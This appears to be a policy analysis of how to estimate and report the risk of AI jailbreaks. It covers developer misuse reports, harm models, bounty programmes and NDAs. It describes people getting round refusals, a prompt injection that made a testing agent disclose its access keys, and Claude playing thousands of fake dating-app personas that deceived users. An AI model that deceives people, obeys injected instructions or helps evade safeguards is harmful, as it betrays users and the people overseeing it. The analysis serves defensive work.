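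In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. Resilient Cyber says the directive formally replaces CVSS with SSVC in federal policy. CISA's bulletin on the directive mentions neither system, but the four factors it lists closely resemble the questions in an SSVC tree. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, agencies must fix flaws that score worst on all four factors within three days. Agencies have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to comply with the directive.

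The four factors have rough counterparts for jailbreaks:

| Factor in the directive | Counterpart for a jailbreak | Who can best judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders reach the system? | Who can use the model, and what can it access? | The developer and the company deploying it |
| Have attackers exploited the flaw? | Have attackers used the technique to do harm? | Mostly the developer |
| Can attackers automate the exploit? | Does the technique work without skilled rewording? | The tester |
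| How much control does it give? | How far does the output help an attacker? | The tester, with expert help |

CISA can answer the second question for software because it keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. There appears to be no such catalogue for jailbreaks.

### What a jailbreak version of EPSS would need

A jailbreak prediction score would first need a stable list of techniques. A CVE entry refers to a specific flaw in specific software, but one jailbreak can have hundreds of variants, and the model it works on may change overnight. Someone would have to decide when two prompts count as the same technique.

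It would also need a record of which techniques attackers went on to use. Security firms can collect this for software by placing sensors across the internet that record what attackers send. But a jailbreak prompt normally goes straight to the developer's servers, where outsiders can't see it. The developer can see the prompt, the answer, the account's history and what the user tried after a refusal. Outsiders can contribute public signals, such as how widely a technique has spread on forums, but they can't test a prediction without the developers' records.

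Counting every use would be misleading. Thousands of curious people may try a popular jailbreak on the day someone posts it, so the chance of use within 30 days would be close to 100% for almost any public jailbreak. The score would have to predict use by people pursuing real harm, which requires judging intent.

Anthropic already makes such judgments. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 for accounts that misuse Claude for hacking. It assigns up to 35 points for the threat the user poses, including intent and skill, up to 35 for how far the model and its interface could enable the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The score draws on the user's prompts, the company's safety classifiers and internal intelligence, most of which no outsider could obtain. The method also rates hacking techniques, such as writing malware,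 but not jailbreaks. It adds up judgments instead of giving a probability, so it couldn't simply replace EPSS, but it shows that a developer holds much of the information needed to estimate how likely a jailbreak is to cause harm.

Even the developers' records have gaps. Anthropic has agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations, and attackers have used this to hide their activity. No developer can see what happens on a rival's service or on a privately run open-weight model. A useful score would therefore need several developers to pool their data, and each would have to trust the others with details of its weaknesses.

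A private list of techniques that developers have caught attackers using would be much easier to start with. It would need no statistical model, and even a yes-or-no entry would help a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

### What attackers have done

Until such data exist, the best evidence about likelihood comes from developers' reports on the attackers they catch. The early reports were undramatic. In January 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda noted that OpenAI and Google had described attackers using AI assistants for debugging, basic scripting and research on evading detection.

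More serious cases followed that year. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used a coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month, and a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Both accounts came from Anthropic, so the many papers and articles that repeat them don't add independent evidence.

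Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these accounts because the records were detailed enough to analyse. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The most common use of Claude was writing malware, in 560 accounts. Only 54 accounts used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, but these had some of the highest risk scores.

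Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used Claude to steal data for extortion, and one breach took only hours from first access to bulk theft. A single French-speaking political hacker targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. One account produced propaganda in the Central African Republic for an influence operation that Anthropic traced to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. A freelance team in Russia built targeting software for attack drones and claimed to have defence ministry funding, which Anthropic couldn't verify.

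### How often attackers needed a jailbreak

No one appears to have published a count of how many of these attackers needed a jailbreak, but the cases suggest that many did not.

Some requests looked harmless, such as those from a Chinese app studio that had Claude play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. These fake people talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single conversation showed the deception or the charges. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

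The classifiers allowed other work. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for one user, for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block it because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed to weaken the virus. In two other cases, scientists redesigned toxins largely unimpeded, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

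Users often worked around refusals. A platform serving virologists, some of them at military institutions, sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. The platform's developers wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the user of the Wagner-linked account attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead.

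The count would also depend on how "jailbreak" is defined. In the extortion campaign against 17 organisations, the attacker gave the AI a false cover story, which some people would call a jailbreak and others an ordinary lie. Many attackers used stolen accounts or hid their location, which defeats access controls but doesn't make the model more likely to answer.

If most attackers don't need a jailbreak, fixing one will prevent little of today's misuse. This may not be true of the best-defended models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models, so the report contains no case of an attacker using the technique that Amazon reported in June. That could mean that the safeguards worked, or that there was too little time to find such a case, since Fable 5 was on sale for only about nine weeks of the nine months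 the report covers and investigations take time.

### What the reports miss

Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse", so readers can't treat the share of cases with a given feature as the share of attackers with it.

Uneven detection further distorts the developer's picture of who is misusing its model. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful attackers use a model, and the developer catches 90% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. It will see 90 careless attackers and 10 careful ones, and might conclude that only a tenth of attackers are careful when half are. Each careful attacker probably also causes more damage.

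The reports can't show how many people gave up after a refusal, and they don't cover attackers who never use a commercial service. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences also ran a separate model on an internal network, where no developer could monitor it.

Developers also can't see what happens to an operation's output once it leaves their service. Anthropic relies on outside reporting to find out, and sometimes the output has little effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but most of those Anthropic found drew little response from real readers. Counting each article as a harm would greatly overstate the effect.

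### A worked estimate

An estimate of yearly harm has to combine what testers know with what they don't. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a jailbreak helps with one kind of cyberattack, and define its expected yearly harm as

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{share who obtain it} \times P(\text{complete output}) \times P(\text{escape detection}) \times \text{uplift} \times \text{harm}$$

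Of 1,000 attackers, 10% obtain the technique, which leaves 100. Half of those get complete output, and 40% of that half escape detection, which leaves 20. The jailbreak raises each remaining attacker's annual chance of a successful attack by 2 percentage points, so the expected increase is 0.4 successful attacks a year. If each does $5 million of damage, the expected harm is $2 million a year.

The table changes one factor at a time and holds the others at their central values.

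| Factor | Central value | Range | Yearly harm over that range | What a typical finding adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | $0.2m to $20m | Nothing |
| Share who obtain the technique | 10% | 1% to 80% | $0.2m to $16m | Something, if it reports the effort |
| Chance of complete output | 50% | 25% to 90% | $1m to $3.6m | A lot |
| Chance of escaping detection | 40% | 10% to 90% | $0.5m to $4.5m | A little |
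| Uplift | 2 points | 0.1 to 10 points | $0.1m to $10m | Little, without a baseline |
| Harm per attack | $5m | $0.5m to $50m | $0.2m to $20m | Nothing |

Testers measure the chance of complete output best, but that factor contributes least to the uncertainty about the likelihood of harm. If each range is the middle 90% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the factors are independent, the top of the combined 90% range is about 12,700 times the bottom. Measuring the chance of complete output perfectly lowers that ratio only to about 11,600. Also knowing exactly how many attackers will obtain the technique would lower it to about 3,900, and adding a perfect measurement of uplift would lower it to about 970.

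These results depend on the invented ranges, and in particular on the assumption that everyone already expected a jailbreak with a fair chance of working. If experts had put the chance of complete output at 1%, because nobody had ever broken the model in this field, the estimate before the finding would have been $40,000, and a jailbreak that works half the time would have raised it fiftyfold.

Multiplying averages can also give a badly wrong estimate when the factors are linked. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 attackers are experts who all obtain the technique and would do $250 million of damage each. About 9% of the other 990 obtain it, and they would do about $2.5 million each. The averages are still 10% and $5 million, so the formula still gives $2 million. Calculating the two groups separately gives nearly $11 million, because the attackers most likely to obtain the technique would also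 do the most damage.

Publication links the factors too, because it lets more attackers obtain the technique but also alerts the developer, who may block it sooner.

### The same jailbreak in different deployments

These figures continue the invented example, with the same jailbreak in four settings:

| Deployment | What changes | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service with monitored accounts | Nothing | $2m |
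| The same service, used through untraceable accounts | 90% escape detection | $4.5m |
| Open-weight copy of the model | Every attacker gets complete output undetected | $100m |
| One company's agent with access to live systems | 20 attackers, uplift of 50 points | $1m for that company |

Monitoring helps only if a ban lasts. After Anthropic shut down the virology platform's accounts in May 2026, the operator was back within days. Attackers also use stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service at the owner's expense, so their activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks, and the political hacker relied on stolen keys for a month. Attackers still lose time and money to bans, so the right figure for attackers with some resources probably lies between the first two rows.

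The open-weight figure is the largest, at $100 million, but almost all of it is the cost of releasing a model with these abilities. The jailbreak adds very little, because refusals are so easy to remove from open-weight models by other means.

The danger from an agent depends more on what it can access than on what information it can provide. A Russian-speaking criminal planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then disclosed the access keys it held. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, targets a model working for someone else, unlike a user's attempt to get forbidden answers. The attacker wanted the keys and learned nothing about hacking from the model. The same instructions would have achieved nothing against a chatbot that held no keys. The attacker went on to try similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days.

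The $1 million in the last row covers one company. If 500 companies ran similar agents and faced similar attackers, the total would be $500 million. A developer that sells the model to all of them may be the only one able to see the whole risk, but each customer decides what its own agent can access.

### Published risk models

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has gone further than most in putting numbers on such a chain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate expected yearly harm as

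$$N \times A \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k) \times D$$

where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. Each *p* is the chance of completing one step of the attack, given that the previous step succeeded. They estimate everything once without AI and again with it, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

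*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state agencies. Experts estimated how each factor would change if an AI model could solve progressively harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to get a distribution of total harm.

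The best AI models of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. In some scenarios AI mainly added attackers or attempts, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage. A test that measures only whether a model can do a task would miss much of this.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk, but this was probably partly an artefact. The researchers had human experts for only one scenario, and for the rest they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists. The simulated specialists often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, and cutting off a long tail of very bad outcomes lowers the average even if AI changes nothing.

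These models contain no term for jailbreaks, because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. One simple way to add safeguards is to suppose that they fail to stop a share *a* of attackers:

$$\text{harm} \approx R_0 + a\,(R_1 - R_0)$$

Here *R₀* is the harm without AI and *R₁* the harm with unrestricted AI. If these are $100 million and $300 million, and safeguards stop 80% of attackers, the expected harm is $140 million. A new jailbreak that raises *a* from 20% to 30% adds $20 million to the expected harm. The formula assumes that blocked attackers do without AI, so it overstates the value of safeguards if those attackers can switch to an equally capable model.

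### A network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables feeding into it. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but Jackson and colleagues put more emphasis on revising the probabilities as incidents and test results come in. Their case study is phishing.

A tiny invented network shows how this works. Suppose attackers use AI to personalise 30% of phishing emails. Recipients click on 10% of the personalised ones and 5% of the others, so the overall click rate is 6.5%. If a new jailbreak raises the AI share to 60%, the click rate rises to 8%. The network also works backwards. With the original figures, if an investigator learns that someone clicked, the chance that AI personalised the email goes up from 30% to 46%:

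$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.10}{0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.46$$

Estimating the likelihood of harm is difficult because reliable numbers are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues warn that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts often disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for their products.

SaferAI's model is also hardest to reconcile with other evidence on phishing. The simulated specialists expected a large effect partly because AI writes good personalised emails. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails crude on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Better writing wouldn't help those scammers. Among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, phishing became 8.6% less common from the first half of the year to the second. That figure covers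 what banned users asked Claude for, not how many phishing emails people received, so it is only weak evidence against the model.

### Are the inputs too uncertain to use?

Plenty of evidence supports the view that such estimates are guesswork. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and only nine took part. One of them estimated the risk with AI at a third of the risk without it, apparently by overlooking the baseline. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the humans sometimes predicted an increase in risk more than 10 times as large as the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

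The defence of numerical estimates is that they reveal where people disagree. Two officials who call a risk "significant" may mean very different things. If one expects 100 attackers and the other 10,000, they know what to investigate. A numerical forecast can also be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in yearly losses and they barely change, the modellers have to explain why.

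This is a good reason to publish estimates but a weak reason to act on the totals. EPSS became useful because it could be trained on data from thousands of exploited flaws a month. Models of jailbreak risk have no comparable record, so their errors can go unnoticed for years.

Comparing the risks of two jailbreaks is more reliable than estimating the total risk from either, because some of the most uncertain quantities cancel out. Suppose a developer has found two jailbreaks of the same model that appeal to the same attackers, give equal uplift and are equally hard to detect. The first works 90% of the time, but only 10% of attackers could obtain it. The second works 30% of the time, and half of them could obtain it. The second carries about 1.7 times the risk, however many attackers there are and however much damage each would do, so the developer should fix it first. A government deciding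 whether to withdraw the model does need to know the number of attackers and the damage they would do, because it has to weigh the total harm against the value of keeping the model available.

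## Incentives of the people who report and grade jailbreaks

Public jailbreak findings are a biased sample of what people have tried, because a finding becomes public only if someone chooses a model to attack, succeeds, and decides that reporting it is worth the effort. Hobbyists seldom write up failed attempts, and paid testers who succeed may have signed nondisclosure agreements.

Publishing only the highest results can make an attack look more successful than it is, even if every tester is honest. Suppose 20 teams each test the same attack on 50 harmful requests, and its true success rate is 50%. By chance, the highest of the 20 results will average about 63%. If only that team publishes, the attack will look about 13 percentage points more successful than it is. The same happens if one team tries 20 equally good variants and reports the best result, unless it tests that variant again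 on new requests.

### Bounty hunters

Developers pay bounty hunters for results that pass a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biology questions without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed would get the full sum, and payment for partial success was at OpenAI's discretion. If ten equally skilled hunters were all certain to succeed eventually, each would earn only $2,500 on average.

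These terms direct effort towards universal jailbreaks, which developers fear most, but give people little reason to report anything less. Someone whose prompt works on four of the five questions may do better to keep working on it than to report it. The second person to find the winning jailbreak also has little reason to report it, so OpenAI may never learn how many people could have found it.

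The earlier GPT-5 programme rewarded partial success more reliably. OpenAI (2025) promised $10,000 to the first team that used several prompts to get all ten questions answered. The GPT-5.5 terms include no fixed prize for this, although an attacker with several narrow jailbreaks can get the same answers as an attacker with one universal jailbreak.

Pay also affects which problems skilled people work on. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). But its top reward for an exceptional security flaw is now nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Someone who could find either has a good reason to look for the security flaw, so a shortage of jailbreak reports may be partly due to the lower pay.

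### Security firms and academics

Security firms gain publicity from alarming findings, and many sell protection against the threats they describe. In November 2026, days after Anthropic's stock market debut, a firm called Alt Security told Newsweek about dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems (Matthews 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*). The researchers had bypassed checks in software made by AWS and did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. These were ordinary software flaws, not jailbreaks. The timing may have been a coincidence, but a story about AWS software would probably have attracted less attention without Anthropic's name in the headline.

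The exaggeration sometimes comes from news coverage rather than the firm reporting the jailbreak. Cisco sells security products, but its report on 15 models included the low success rates along with the high ones. A news site linked the 88% figure to bioweapons.

Academics need results that reviewers find interesting, and a new attack that does no better than an old one is hard to publish. Nobody seems to have measured how much this pressure distorts jailbreak research. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised two studies for unequal numbers of tries, and both mismatches made the new attack or the jailbreaks look stronger. This is indirect evidence of distortion, as one would expect such errors if researchers check disappointing results more carefully than exciting ones, but two examples picked by critics are not a representative sample. Academics can also build a career on showing that published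 numbers are wrong, and several of the studies on grading and the jailbreak tax showed this.

### Independent jailbreakers and non-profits

Many independent jailbreakers publish on social media, where the first person to break a famous new model gets much more attention than the tenth. This encourages them to announce quickly and choose shocking outputs, which may be of little use to an attacker. Soon after Fable 5's launch, the pseudonymous researcher Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed its safeguards and obtained harmful material on hacking and chemistry. He later posted what he described as the model's hidden instructions. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic disputed the jailbreak claim. Outsiders could still look at the examples and judge for themselves.

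Non-profits that want stricter rules benefit when current safeguards look weak. FAR.AI's announcement overstated what its $58 jailbreak of Grok 4.5 could do, an error consistent with this incentive. However, FAR.AI's leaderboard gave Anthropic and OpenAI very good results, which a group interested only in raising alarm could have left out.

### Partners and rivals

A company that sells or invests in a model normally loses money when the model is withdrawn, so its reports against that model are somewhat more credible. Amazon was both an investor and a seller when it reported the Fable 5 finding, and Axios wondered why it would do such harm to a company in which it had a large stake. But Amazon also develops competing models, so it also had an interest in the model's withdrawal.

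Rivals have a simpler incentive to report jailbreaks, because a shutdown helps them even if the finding is minor. Axios did not name the other companies that called officials before the shutdown, so the public can't tell whether any of them competed with Anthropic. No public evidence shows that a rival exaggerated a jailbreak, but exaggeration in a private phone call to an official would leave little evidence.

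### What the developers' terms allow

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Most of what follows on Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) comes from their account. Information on two of the rewards comes from Quinn, who covered OpenAI's public safety bounty, and from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that describes Anthropic's biology programme.

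| Channel | Jailbreaks covered | Who can take part | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | None | Anyone | $7,500, for other flaws |
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal, biology | Accepted or invited applicants | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Cyber | Anyone | None |
| Google, feedback buttons and forms | No way to describe a technique | Any user | None |
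| SpaceXAI, safety email address | Any | Anyone | None |

Both biology bounties require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 terms cover every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. The Fable 5 cyber programme is much more open. Researchers sign no NDA, can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

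In March, OpenAI (2026) launched its public safety bounty, which mainly covers problems such as prompt injection that hijacks another user's AI agent. The hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, as do the flaw-reporting programmes of Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta, where they have them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address, with partly redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

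Researchers also face legal risk, because asking a model for harmful content breaks developers' usage policies. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. But standard security programmes often exclude jailbreaks, so their safe harbours may not protect people who test for them. This risk is more likely to deter a university with cautious lawyers than an anonymous hobbyist, which further skews who reports jailbreaks.

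### The argument that secrecy hides the true picture

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these arrangements keep governments and the public from seeing how weak the safeguards are. Researchers who join a bounty programme may have to stay silent indefinitely. Those who refuse have no safe way to report a dangerous biological jailbreak directly to the developer, and many post their findings on X instead. The NDAs also don't clearly allow a researcher to tell more than one company about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

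They also object to developers grading the submissions themselves, often by unpublished criteria. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and confirming a universal jailbreak would undermine that claim. The NDA prevents the researcher from appealing the grade to anyone else.

Both writers have a stake in the argument, because a new system with more bounties and independent graders would benefit people like them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does the kind of paid or commissioned testing that their proposals would expand, including work for OpenAI and on behalf of the EU AI Office. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS, has found several universal jailbreaks and had at least one report ignored. But FAR.AI also depends on developers for access and work, so Gleave takes a risk by criticising them. The essay discloses both writers' affiliations.

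Their description of the rules is reliable, since anyone can check it against the published terms. They have much less evidence that developers systematically grade too low. FAR.AI's experience of developers disputing severity is consistent with that claim, but also with researchers often overrating their own discoveries. To settle the question, independent experts would need to regrade a sample of past submissions without seeing the developer's grades. No developer appears to have published such a check.

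The secrecy also makes good results hard to interpret. When a developer announces that a bounty produced no universal jailbreak, readers can't tell how many other bounties ended differently and went unannounced. Developers do sometimes publish bad results. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5.6 system card that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. But that disclosure was OpenAI's choice, which a bounty hunter under an NDA doesn't have.

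### Why developers want secrecy

There are good reasons not to publish a working jailbreak. Criminals could use it before the developer fixes it, and the same technique may work on other models whose developers don't know about it yet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and they cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. In biology, the model's answers may also stay dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed.

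These reasons justify keeping prompts and dangerous outputs secret, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was or how long it took to fix. The software industry's usual compromise is an embargo of a few months, during which researchers can still warn affected companies privately. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

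Publicity may also help get flaws fixed. Alt Security said that fixes were available for the five flaws it had publicly identified, while many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unpatched. But the firm may have waited for each fix before naming the flaw in public.

A permanent NDA could conceal a failed fix like the one alleged in a recent dispute. A researcher who worked with staff at CERT/CC, the centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, he retried one of them and the same prompts still worked, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of his article in IEEE Spectrum. He also says Anthropic didn't answer his later reports. This is only his account,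 and some of the outputs from his research, such as recipes for petrol bombs, would add little to what an attacker can find elsewhere. But if his reports had been subject to the terms of Anthropic's biology bounty, he would have needed the company's permission to say publicly that the fix had failed.

Developers have other reasons for excluding jailbreaks from ordinary bug bounties. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, OpenAI said in 2023 that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they aren't individual bugs. Google similarly says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Unlike most software bugs, which come from a specific piece of faulty code, a jailbreak may exploit a general weakness with endless variants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of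 jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable 5 within weeks, which partly supports their argument, but the classifier also blocked more harmless requests.

Developers also need to keep trivial reports from overwhelming their staff. OpenAI's public programme rejects jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find, which is a sensible filter based on the idea of uplift. But the programme also excludes serious jailbreaks, and the private programme accepts only those in biology. Jailbreaks also usually fall outside OpenAI's (2025) policy on CVEs, the public identifiers for software flaws. The policy covers technical flaws that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software and data, and a forbidden answer usually threatens none of these.

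### Liability and the fear of a ban

Developers may also have legal reasons to avoid looking closely at a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. A company creates such a record when it acknowledges a report, grades it as critical and takes three months to fix the jailbreak.

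There is little direct evidence that this fear makes developers ignore reports. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI, and later withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start. This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that it ignores reports for that reason, since an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered. Ignoring a report is a poor legal strategy if the sender has kept a copy, because a court could judge silence more harshly than a slow fix.

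Since June 2026, developers have had a stronger reason to fear jailbreak reports. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks after a finding that Anthropic considered minor. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. While the model was offline, White House officials told Anthropic to make it completely unjailbreakable before releasing it, according to WIRED reporting summarised in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026). The government lifted the controls five days after that article, although Anthropic's fix targeted one technique. Officials had therefore either dropped the demand or never meant it literally.

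If any jailbreak can get a model withdrawn, a developer loses as much from a trivial finding as from a serious one, so it has a strong incentive to call every finding trivial or to avoid inviting outsiders to test. Researchers who want the model to stay available also have a reason not to report jailbreaks. These incentives are probably strongest for the most capable models, which are the ones the public most needs information about. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other developers' models as national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. People can therefore report jailbreaks of weaker models with less fear of causing a ban.

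The threat of a ban can also improve safety. Anthropic set up its open cyber programme only after the shutdown, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to this outside pressure. They see no such pressure in biology, where Anthropic's programme is still closed even though the potential harm is at least as great.

### How far a report should move a reader

Search effort differs enormously between models, and it affects how much a report reveals. Suppose a model is either weak, so that finding a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours on average, or strong, so that it takes 10,000. A reader initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the chance of success per hour is constant and every success becomes public, then after *H* hours of searching by everyone combined, a report makes the probability that the model is weak

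$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{1-e^{-H/100}}{(1-e^{-H/100})+(1-e^{-H/10{,}000})}$$

The table gives this probability for different amounts of searching, along with the probability if nobody reports a jailbreak.

| Hours of searching | Chance the model is weak, after a report | Chance the model is weak, after no report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 48% |
| 100 | 98% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 91% | Under 1% |
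| 20,000 | 54% | Under 1% |

If people search every model for 20,000 hours, a report barely changes the reader's original 50% estimate, because someone will usually break even a strong model in that time. The absence of a report is more informative. If people search for only 10 hours, a report is nearly decisive, but the absence of one is almost no evidence.

Comparing models is harder when people search only one of them thoroughly. For example, people might attack a famous model for 20,000 hours and report a jailbreak, but attack an obscure model for only 10 hours and report none. A reader who knows these hours should put the chance of weakness at 54% for the famous model and 48% for the obscure one. A reader who wrongly assumes 100 hours for each would say 98% and 27%, and might advise a customer to switch to the obscure model on almost no evidence.

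Secrecy mainly weakens the evidence from an absence of public reports. If NDAs hide 90% of successful jailbreaks for weak and strong models alike, then 100 hours without a public report leaves the chance that a model is weak at 48% instead of 27%. The reports that do get out are as informative as before, because the NDAs hide the same share for both kinds of model. They would not be equally informative if developers suppressed the most embarrassing findings more often.

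The example assumes that a report is true and that all models are one of two types. Some real models may be much stronger than the strong type, or impossible to break with known methods. A confirmed universal jailbreak of a model like Fable 5, which had survived thousands of hours of testing, would at least rule out that the model is impossible to break with known methods.

### A jailbreak that nobody could check

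In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator said he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it, partly to avoid "more model bans". Without the technique or a set of outputs, outsiders could not tell whether it worked, how many kinds of request it covered or how accurate the answers were.

His explanation is plausible. A minor finding had taken Fable 5 off the market a month earlier, and anyone who enjoys using or testing these models would want to avoid a repeat. Most security professionals would also recommend withholding a dangerous technique, as long as he told the developer. But someone with no universal jailbreak could have made the same announcement and gained the same attention, with little risk of being caught.

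The more often people make such a claim falsely, the less it should persuade a reader. In the example with 100 hours of searching, the reader starts with a 50% chance of weakness, and a report that can't be false raises it to 98%. If there is a 10% chance that someone will claim success when nobody has succeeded, the report raises it to only 86%. If there is a 50% chance of such a false claim, the report raises it to only 62%.

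Dismissing the claim entirely would be a mistake too, because AISI and others have found universal jailbreaks in very well-defended models. The claim also shows that fear of a ban can influence what a prominent jailbreaker says he will publish. A government that reacts strongly to every public finding may see fewer of them, including serious ones.

A trusted tester could settle such a claim without making the technique public. The tester would choose questions the jailbreaker hadn't seen, run the technique on them and publish only the success rate and a rough severity level. This would require a willing organisation that the jailbreaker trusted not to pass the finding to officials who might ban the model.

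### Public rubrics and independent grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its grading criteria in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. The draft CJS scale is that detailed for cyberattacks, although graders would still disagree about capability gain. But once developers publish their criteria, hunters will work towards whatever earns points, as they do with 0DIN's formula. If a rubric rewards breadth, they will submit broad jailbreaks whether or not those help an attacker.

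Their other proposals for developers address the incentive to grade low more directly. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count such cases in published statistics. A company that overruled experts every month would then look bad, even if each finding stayed secret. This seems the most useful of the easy remedies, because it needs no new institution and lets outsiders notice systematic undergrading.

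Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it, but its Fable 5 cyber programme pays nothing. Some skilled people also dislike the terms of the paid programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Hacker News users who objected to OpenAI's NDA, including one who was interested in the subject but thought the NDA asked too much. These comments are weak evidence of how many good testers stay away.

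### A clearing house

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would accept reports all year and grade them on a common scale. It would warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, then help the researcher publish after an embargo. The participating developers would fund the bounties, which would leave the organisation partly dependent on them, but less so than if a single developer paid for each report.

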